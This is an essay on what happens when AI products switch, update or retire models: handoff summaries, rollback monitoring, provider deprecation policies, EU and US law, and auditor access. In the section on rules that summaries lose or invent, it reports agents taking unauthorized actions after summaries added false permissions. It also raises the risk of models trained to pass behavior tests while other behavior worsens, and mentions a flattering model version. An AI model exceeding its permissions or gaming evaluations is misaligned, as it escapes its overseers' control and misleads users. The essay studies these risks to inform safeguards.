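Later work has mostly addressed narrower problems. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with image classifiers that must learn new categories without forgetting the old ones. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* teaches a model to decline unanswerable questions while limiting how many previously correct answers it loses. A similar limit could help chatbots, because a new safety measure can also turn good answers into refusals.

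### One model for quick and slow answers

OpenAI has also made consistent style a stated goal. In August 2026, it updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT so that Plus and Pro subscribers got the same model for both instant answers and deeper reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), choosing higher effort should feel as if the model is taking extra time, not as if a model with a different tone has taken over.

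Using one model removes a handoff, which is more direct than training two models to sound alike. But the announcement includes measurements only of factual errors, not of consistency, so it's unclear how well the update met its aim. The chat version also differed from the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Work and Codex products. With GPT-6, two months later, moving up to the Pro level again meant switching models.

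### Choosing when to switch

Keeping one model for a whole conversation avoids the switch effect. After a fallback, Anthropic's sticky routing keeps the conversation on the fallback model, and Bricken and colleagues advise developers who write their own fallback to do the same. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would rather stay with the weaker model or switch back.

Waiting until a task is finished to switch models avoids handing over a half-written answer, but the new model can still pick up the old one's habits. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models between related tasks, such as successive purchases within one budget. When the larger of two Qwen models took over from the smaller one, it mentioned the budget and checked its work much less often than usual. Models generally did worse after taking over from a weaker one and better after taking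 over from a stronger one. The pattern held when the researchers compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures.

Switching models between tasks is a sensible precaution, but researchers have not properly tested it. A proper test would use the same tasks throughout and switch models between tasks in some runs and midway through a task in others.

### Summaries, notes and fresh starts

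The evidence for summaries is better. In their coding tests, Ganz and colleagues replaced the record of earlier steps with a summary written by either the old or the new model, and also gave the new model the edited files. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Handoff | Full history | Summary by old model | Summary by new model | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
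| Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 69.2%, $1.61 | 71.8%, $0.75 | 69.6%, $0.98 | 72.4%, $0.81 |
| Luna → Sol | 67.5%, $0.36 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Opus 4.7 → Haiku 4.5 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 60.9%, $0.59 |
| Sol → Luna | 81.0%, $0.41 | 79.8%, $0.43 | 80.4%, $0.42 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

Summaries made little difference to the number of tasks solved. Their main benefit was lower cost, and a summary by Haiku cut the cost of moving to Opus by more than half. With the GPT pair, leaving out the history altogether helped the strong model much more than either summary did.

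KC and Budathoki tested notes passed between models of roughly similar ability. Some notes were free-form, and others had fixed fields such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts. With either kind, the median number of steps was 20% to 46% lower than with the files alone, but the solve rate clearly rose for only one of the three models. The notes were about 10,000 characters long including the task, compared with 87,000 for the full log, but models given the full log took fewer steps and usually solved more tasks.

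Choi and colleagues found larger effects in shopping, travel planning and web search. When DeepSeek took over from a small Qwen model, a summary raised DeepSeek's success rate from 38.6% to 43.8%, still below what it achieved alone. When the small model took over from DeepSeek, a summary lowered the small model's rate from 28.2% to 16.9%. They then tested a rule for conversations that switch back and forth between a strong and a weak model. The strong model gets summaries of the weak model's work but its own work in full, and the weak model gets the full history. This beat giving both models the full history in all 16 comparisons, by 0.6 to 18.6 points.

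These results support passing on a summary or starting fresh when moving to a stronger model, and passing on the full history when moving to a weaker one. But all of them come from agents that complete tasks. A summary of a personal conversation might lose the tone, and no one seems to have measured that.

Khraishi and colleagues also suggest giving the new model a short instruction about the handoff, but they didn't test this.

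### Rules that summaries lose or invent

A summary can also change what the next model believes it may do. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), researchers gave one agent a restriction to pass on to another. The restriction always survived when passed on directly. It survived in only 66% of cases when the handoff put a deadline first, and in 66% when the handoff left an unresolved approval for the next agent. The researchers designed these handoffs to weaken the restriction, so ordinary summaries may weaken it less often.

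In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for rules that agents had invented in their own summaries. Two open models added unsupported restrictions to 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, and unsupported permissions to 0.1% and 1.3%. False permissions were rarer but more dangerous. When Chu replaced them with neutral text, runs with unauthorized actions fell from 24 of 120 to 7. In a later set, they fell less, from 17 of 48 to 11.

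The safest approach is probably to copy rules, permissions and promises word for word and summarize only the rest. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) includes one such design, a form with separate fields for facts and for the limits attached to them. In the earlier refund example, the note would quote the promise from turn 2, so the next model could not drop the promise or make it more generous.

### Watching what happens after a switch

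Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each turn and checking the first replies after every switch. Recording the model takes almost no effort. Bricken and colleagues warn developers to record the model that the API reports as having answered, not the one requested, because the two differ whenever a fallback occurs. It also makes sense to store the system prompt version and the settings, because a change in either can look like a change of model.

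No one has measured how many problems such logs prevent, but other methods depend on them. For example, a developer can't summarize only the weaker model's work without knowing which turns that model wrote.

The first replies after a switch are hard to check. Conversations that switch models often contain a difficult question or a flagged topic, so developers who compare them with average conversations would blame the new model for problems that were already there. Developers can make a fairer comparison by replaying the same conversations with the model that would otherwise have answered. Small changes also take a lot of data to detect. A team would need about 1,100 replies from each model to reliably detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75%.

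Ordinary variation can also look like an effect of switching models. In Williams and colleagues' study, the rate of the typical kind of misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes changed the system prompt during those weeks, which may explain part of the weekly variation.

*CARE* (2026) describes a customer service agent that combines several of these checks. A candidate model must first pass a fixed set of simulated conversations. The system then inspects the candidate's work and compares it with the current model on live traffic. Monitoring continues after release, and the system tries to trace each failure to the model or to another cause, such as its instructions or tools, so that developers don't retrain a model to fix a broken tool.

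A team could also keep the old model for requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this with small open models, sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Of the three cases they discuss, only one had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a test of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. In the other two, the switch lost nearly as many good new answers as it saved old ones, or more. The most useful warning sign also differed from one update to the next, and some signs require running both models on every request, so this method isn't yet practical for most developers.

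### Stability and improvement

A model that never changed an answer would have no negative flips, but it would also never correct a mistake. Training for compatibility can also preserve mistakes, though to a lesser extent. MUSCLE pulls the new model toward the old one wherever the new one is wrong, even if the old one was wrong too. Echterhoff and colleagues also tried copying the old model only where it was right. On a test of everyday reasoning, this version cut negative flips by 20%, compared with 34% for standard MUSCLE, and improved accuracy less.

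Echterhoff and colleagues argue that keeping an error can even help users who have learned to work around it. The experiment with the AI assistant Marvin supports this for people who know the old model's weaknesses well. New users lack that knowledge, however, and some errors are too harmful to keep. Echterhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their method might pass on the old model's biases, which they didn't test. When the old model is much weaker, matching it can also make the new one less accurate. Phi 1 solved only 3% of the math problems, and training its successor to match it reduced the successor's accuracy from 30% to 27%.

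Counting all negative flips (cases the old model passed and the new one fails) equally is a poor way to decide whether to upgrade. One new wrong dose from a medical chatbot matters more than 50 reworded answers. A team could reject any upgrade that breaks a short list of critical cases, set a looser limit for the rest, and have someone check whether the old answer in each failed case was actually right. It could also stay on a pinned snapshot while it fixes the problems, but only until the provider retires that version.

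## What are users and auditors promised, and what should they be promised?

Developers who use an API can get a model whose weights won't change, and usually some weeks or months of notice before it is retired. Chatbot users get less. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish release notes, but of the two only Anthropic promises to label every switch to another model for safety reasons and to offer a setting that prevents such switches. EU consumer law lets people cancel a service after a harmful change, but neither that law nor the main AI laws in the EU, California and New York require a company to disclose which of its models wrote a reply.

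Companies could easily provide labels and dated change logs, so users can reasonably demand them now. A promise that behavior will stay the same is harder to define and keep.

### What developers get

The table compares the three companies' rules for developers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Dated snapshots | All model IDs, but not the older aliases | "Stable" names, which "usually don't change" |
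| Names that move | Aliases such as `chat-latest` | Short names of models older than the 4.6 generation | "Latest" aliases, after two weeks' notice |
| Notice before retirement | Six months; three for specialized variants; as little as two weeks for previews | At least 60 days | At least two weeks for previews; varies for stable models |
| Requests for a retired model | Fail | Fail | Often go to a newer model |
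| Dated change log | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control over automatic safety switches | No general promise | Off unless the developer turns it on | No general promise |

Anthropic now gives less notice than it used to. Its *Model deprecations* shows that when the company announced in 2025 that it would retire Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, it gave developers about six months to replace them. For every retirement date it set in 2026, it gave 60 to 62 days' notice, barely more than the minimum it promises. Anthropic also gives each current model a date before which it doesn't expect to retire it, normally a year after release, but it calls these dates tentative.

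OpenAI promises six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. GPT-5 and o3 got six months. But on October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would leave the API on January 14, 2027, three months later. OpenAI may count these as specialized variants, though they don't seem to be, and it gives no reason in its schedule for the shorter notice.

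Google's "stable" model names offer the least continuity. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and by October 8 it was sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The change log has no earlier warning of the switch.

On September 18, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro about six weeks later, on November 2, and began sending its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash on December 1, at the newer model's prices. Google also warned of changes that could break existing software.

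Google can replace even its best models soon after launching them. It launched Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 as its most capable model. On December 1 it announced that it would send requests for Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, nine weeks after the launch. The price per token is the same, but Google warned that Carbon can use more tokens for thinking, so developers may pay more and wait longer for the same request.

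On its cloud platform, Google follows a different rule. Requests for a retired model there typically return an error, according to Google's *model versions*.

It isn't obvious whether requests to a retired model should return an error or go to a newer model. If a shop's support assistant stops working at midnight because its model has been retired, customers get no help until someone fixes the code, so the shop would probably prefer a newer model to an error. A researcher halfway through a study would prefer the error, because a silent replacement would mix two models' answers in the same data. Google could satisfy both by letting developers choose. Until it does, they have to check regularly which model is answering.

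### What a fixed snapshot leaves free to change

Anthropic promises never to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model ID, but the router, classifiers and sampling logic can still change. Anthropic doesn't define "configuration", so developers can't tell exactly what the promise covers beyond the weights.

Several changes outside the weights have affected developers:

- Classifiers: Fable 5's score on a coding benchmark fell after Anthropic added a new cybersecurity classifier in July 2026.
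- Serving software: a bug in how OpenAI processed images made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding them. OpenAI released the models on September 22, 2026, and fixed the bug three days later, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. It advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations.
- Interface: in *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior*, researchers reported that the same models behaved differently through two of OpenAI's APIs, in some cases substantially. They suspected that this affected only fine-tuned models but hadn't checked.
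- Default settings: on October 30, 2026, OpenAI's Agents API began shortening long conversations in the background unless the developer chose otherwise. OpenAI warned that this could use more tokens.

The image bug also shows why nobody should want a promise that nothing will change. Developers were surely glad of the fix, but anyone who had tested the models on September 23 needed to know that their scores were for a system that no longer existed. OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends that developers use fixed versions and run their own evaluations, which is good advice because neither is enough alone.

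### What chat users get

ChatGPT users can choose a model by name from a menu, but not a dated snapshot. Developers can follow the chatbot's model through the alias `chat-latest`. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced the alias in May 2026 and had repointed it four times by November 24. The *Changelog* gives the date of each switch but doesn't describe how the model's behavior changed.

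In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a researcher asked for dated snapshots of GPT-5's chat model so that others could reproduce published work. The request is modest, because the researcher was happy for OpenAI to keep its system prompt secret as long as the behavior stayed fixed.

OpenAI also changes settings in ChatGPT without promising notice. In February 2026, it wrote that it periodically adjusts how long its reasoning models think by default, based on experiments, and would keep doing so. In the same note, it disclosed January's cuts and another from February 3.

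Claude's users can see when a safety classifier has switched models, and can turn such switches off. They have less protection against other changes, as the faults in Claude Code showed. Google's published promises about Gemini versions are addressed to developers, so they don't help people who use only the Gemini app.

OpenAI has sometimes asked users before switching them to a smaller model. In November 2025, Codex began offering GPT-5-Codex-Mini to people who had used 90% of their five-hour limit. In March 2026, ChatGPT's fallback to GPT-5.4 mini switched users without asking. Both let people keep working, but only Codex users could choose to wait for the better model.

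### What the law requires

In the EU, the most relevant law is Directive 2019/770, which covers consumers' contracts for digital services. Article 19 applies when a company supplies a service over time and changes it beyond what is needed to keep it as the contract and the law require. The company may do this only if:

- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it;
- the consumer pays nothing extra;
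- the company informs the consumer clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice. The consumer can cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. But the consumer has no right to cancel if the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

Suppose a subscriber in France pays for ChatGPT mainly to write with one model, and OpenAI removes it. If the loss is more than minor, the subscriber can cancel and recover money paid for the remaining months, but can't make OpenAI keep the model. This remedy is weak for someone who wants the old model back, and weaker still for free users. The directive covers many people who provide personal data instead of paying, but they could already leave whenever they liked.

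The directive fits updates better than routing. Removing a model clearly changes the service. Sending one message in fifty to another model might count as a change, or it might be part of the service the consumer agreed to, especially if the contract mentions it. No court seems to have decided this. Businesses that build on an API aren't consumers, so they depend on their contracts.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date for regulators and to give current information to businesses that build on their models. Article 50 requires that people be able to learn that they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't require that they be able to learn which model it is.

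The act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as some used to screen job applicants. A substantial modification generally requires a new assessment before the system can go back into use. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified and had assessed in advance don't count as substantial. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

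In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. The commission considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. A reseller that charges for Claude but serves a cheaper model fits this description well. A company that puts one model's name on another's reply might fit it too. It is less clear whether an unannounced update is deceptive, particularly if the terms of service say that models may change. Individuals can't sue under the federal act, but many states have similar laws that let them.

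Medical devices have the most developed rules on planned changes. Since 2022, Section 515C of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. For software that uses AI, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects the plan to describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, set out the tests each change must pass, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but any other significant change still needs one.

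A company whose software looks for tumors in scans could use such a plan to propose retraining the software every year and releasing the new version only if it finds at least as many tumors and raises no more false alarms. The rule doesn't apply to general chatbots, which usually aren't medical devices, but a chatbot company could make a similar commitment by stating in advance what it may change and which test results would stop a release.

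California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to model updates but not to routing. Under SB 53, a developer of frontier models, the most heavily trained ones, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. This gives them a lot of discretion, and an update that only makes replies shorter and less bulleted would probably not qualify. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and, as amended, closely follows the California law. Both laws mainly address catastrophic risks, so they don't help a customer when a different model answers their billing question.

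### Seven possible guarantees

The table lists seven guarantees from weakest to strongest.

| Guarantee | Purpose | Main cost to the company | Who offers it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label on each reply | Shows which model wrote it | Very low, except in voice products | Anthropic after a safety fallback; APIs usually name the model |
| A dated change log | Helps people connect odd behavior with a change | Staff time and some embarrassment | All three companies, with gaps |
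| Advance notice | Gives people time to test and adapt | Running the old version for longer | All three for many retirements, but rarely for other updates |
| No switch without consent | Lets people refuse a model they didn't choose | Interrupted conversations | Anthropic, by default on its API and as a setting in its apps |
| A fixed version for a set term | Lets people finish a product or study | Servers for several versions at once | Anthropic in part, with tentative earliest retirement dates |
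| A measured limit on behavioral change | Protects the behavior people depend on | Repeated testing and delayed releases | None of the three, it seems |
| Continued access to retired models | Lets people repeat old work or keep a preferred model | Servers for very few users | OpenAI in some cases, by arrangement with its sales team |

The guarantees are ordered by how much they restrict the company, not by how much good they do. A label hardly restricts the company, yet it would have saved many people from wondering whether a model had changed. Continued access restricts it the most, but most users would never need it.

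### Labels, consent and the risk of probing

The best objection to labels is that visible measures are easier to probe, which is the reason Anthropic gave for hiding a safeguard in Fable 5. This is a real drawback, but open refusals have it too, and companies accept it.

A sensible compromise is for the company to disclose that a switch occurred but not exactly what triggered it. Anthropic already does this on its API. The response usually includes a broad category for the refusal, but not the words that triggered the classifier. Anthropic also doesn't publish the routing table that determines which model takes over by default. An attacker therefore learns little more than a refusal would have revealed.

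This secrecy hurts innocent users. A nurse may learn that a biology classifier caused a switch, but not that one paragraph in an attached file triggered it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes two programs that give vetted cybersecurity and life sciences organizations access with fewer of these restrictions. These programs don't help a person with one flagged question, who can only edit the message, use another model or send feedback. A company that withholds the trigger should at least let such users ask for a review, and tell them if the block was a mistake.

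The reason for a switch can be sensitive. Someone who has just described a breakup might not want a notice saying the company thinks they are in crisis. The label could name the model, and the company could give the reason only to users who ask. This seems kinder than hiding the switch, although nobody has tested how people in distress react to either.

Users can have a right to refuse a switch without being able to bypass the safeguard that triggers it, provided that refusing doesn't get them the first model's answer. When a Claude user turns off automatic switching, for example, a flagged request pauses the conversation, so the safeguard still works. Developers have more control because they can name up to three fallback models in advance and choose ones they have already tested.

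For people in danger, a pause could be worse than an unwanted switch, so a company could reasonably continue the conversation on the model it considers safest and disclose the change. It has much less reason to switch without consent when the purpose is to save money or enforce a usage limit. In those cases, it could ask, "Continue with the smaller model or wait until 3 p.m.?" The user could answer in a few seconds and save the choice for next time.

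### Change logs, notice and urgent fixes

Companies should include dates in their change logs, even though they could fairly object that a complete log would bury important changes under hundreds of trivial ones. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked when an alias had changed, which a list of names and dates would have answered. Someone replied that OpenAI made some of these changes "in sneaky stealth".

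A log would be more useful if it also recorded which part of the system changed, which products the change affected, and whether developers should repeat their tests. OpenAI covered most of this in a few sentences in its entry on the image bug. Companies could record that they had changed a safety prompt or a classifier without disclosing the prompt's wording or the classifier's details.

Urgent safety fixes can't wait for a notice period. Nobody would have been better off if OpenAI had given six months' warning before withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o. A government order may also leave a company only hours to comply. Notice requirements therefore need an exception for emergencies, which OpenAI's retirement policy already has.

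A company can call almost any change a safety matter. It would be less tempted to do this if it announced every emergency change on the day it took effect, unless a specific attack made that dangerous, and later explained why the change couldn't wait. New phrasing, a different default thinking time or a cheaper fallback is rarely an emergency. A week's notice of such changes would give many developers time to replay a few hundred saved conversations, provided they could already try the new version.

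### Fixed terms and limits on change

A fixed version can preserve a fault, and each extra version takes up servers that the company could use for newer models. But people who build products need to know how long their work will last. Anthropic's approach is the most useful of the three because, when it launches a model, it gives the earliest date it expects to retire it. Even so, a developer who adopts a model ten months after its release may have only two months left to use it, since Anthropic can announce the retirement just 60 days ahead.

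A firm term of one year from launch, followed by six months' notice, would suit most products better and would have prevented Google from replacing Gemini 4 Argon after nine weeks. The company would have to run more versions at once, so it might charge more for them or release fewer. Many developers would probably accept either in exchange for fewer migrations.

A company could promise that the share of ordinary medical questions its chatbot refuses won't rise by more than two percentage points after an update. Such a promise can work even though sampling makes an unchanged model give different replies, because it limits how often the chatbot refuses, not how its exact wording varies.

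Such a promise is testable. If the old version refuses 5% of these questions and the new version refuses at the same rate, a test with about 1,500 separate replies from each would have at least a four-in-five chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that any rise is below two percentage points. A smaller test would often fail to clear a harmless update. The company would need separate limits for other behavior, such as giving correct doses or asking before deleting files.

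The more serious objection is that a company might train its models to pass the test while other behavior gets worse. Keeping the questions private, changing the test regularly, and having customers run tests would help. Limiting changes to all behavior would block improvements, and people disagree about which habits of a chatbot are faults. Limits therefore make most sense in contracts for a specific use, where a hospital or bank can list the behavior it depends on. The FDA's change plans are a good model.

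### Access to retired models

Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and acknowledges that this has downsides for users and researchers. It has committed to preserving the weights long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again someday, but researchers can't run experiments on a model while its weights are only in storage. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model shuts down, which will mostly help large companies.

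Keeping every retired model running all day would waste a lot of hardware on a few users, and researchers rarely need instant replies. A company could instead load each old model for a few days every quarter, run the experiments that people had submitted, and then free the servers. This would be much cheaper, and would let researchers check published results that they currently can't reproduce.

Research access to an old model wouldn't satisfy someone who misses it as a companion. The main objection to giving these users access is safety rather than cost, since the old model may lack newer protections or encourage delusions. Publishing the weights would let people run the model themselves, but the company could never withdraw or repair it. A paid service with current classifiers around the old model would be safer, though those classifiers might change the behavior people wanted back. On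 balance, the case for research access is much stronger than the case for a permanent right to any favorite model.

### What auditors need

Auditors need more than labels and release notes to check whether a company's claims about its system are true. One thing they need is a record, for every turn, of which model the user requested, which one answered, why they differed if they did, and which versions of the system prompt, classifiers and settings were in use. Anthropic's API already supplies the model names and, when a classifier causes a fallback, usually a broad reason. It doesn't supply the classifier's version, so an outsider who sees more fallbacks in July than in June can't tell whether the classifier or the questions changed.

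For many checks, such as measuring how often a router sends paying users to a smaller model, these records need to include only the model names, times and reason codes, not the conversations. An auditor would need to read some conversations to judge whether a switch was justified, and should do so under strict privacy rules.

Auditors also need reference snapshots to compare with the live system. OpenAI will remove the GPT-4.1 snapshot from its API in January 2027. After that, outsiders won't be able to collect more evidence about why the model's investment decisions differed between 2025 and 2026, unless OpenAI gives them access to a preserved copy.

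Live models are also becoming harder for outsiders to test. The cheapest methods for detecting a change rely on log probabilities or on setting the temperature to zero. GPT-6 Astra offers neither log probabilities nor custom temperatures, and Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026. Google deprecated the setting in July. The companies may have good reasons, such as making distillation harder or simplifying their software. But as outsiders become able to measure less, they depend more on the companies' own records, which strengthens the case for giving auditors special access.

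The hardest thing to establish is that the system an auditor tested is the one the public uses. A company could give the auditor the right weights but leave out the router, or include a classifier that it later replaces. One check is to rerun a random sample of real requests on the tested system and compare its replies with those users received. The auditor should choose the sample, because the company could pick requests that never triggered a switch between models.

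Recent agreements make such checks more realistic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

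People with this kind of access could verify things that outside tests can't. They could ask for a list of every safeguard that weakens a model without notifying the user, or compare a sample of routing decisions with the company's public statements. They could also see the exact triggers that are hidden from users, which would make the compromise on disclosure much easier to accept. Whether they do any of this depends on their scope and priorities, and a handful of people who are also studying catastrophic risks may never look at the router.

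Delays and redactions matter more here than in most audits because changes can be short-lived. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning lasted 15 days, so a report three months later would have come too late for the users affected by the bug. The companies could agree in advance to let assessors publish immediately that the deployed system differs from the one the company described, and add the details later.

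Embedded assessors could also make system fingerprints more trustworthy. A company could promise to change the fingerprint whenever it changes the weights, system prompt, classifiers or default settings. The assessors could look up what each fingerprint stood for and check that the company hadn't changed the system without changing the fingerprint.
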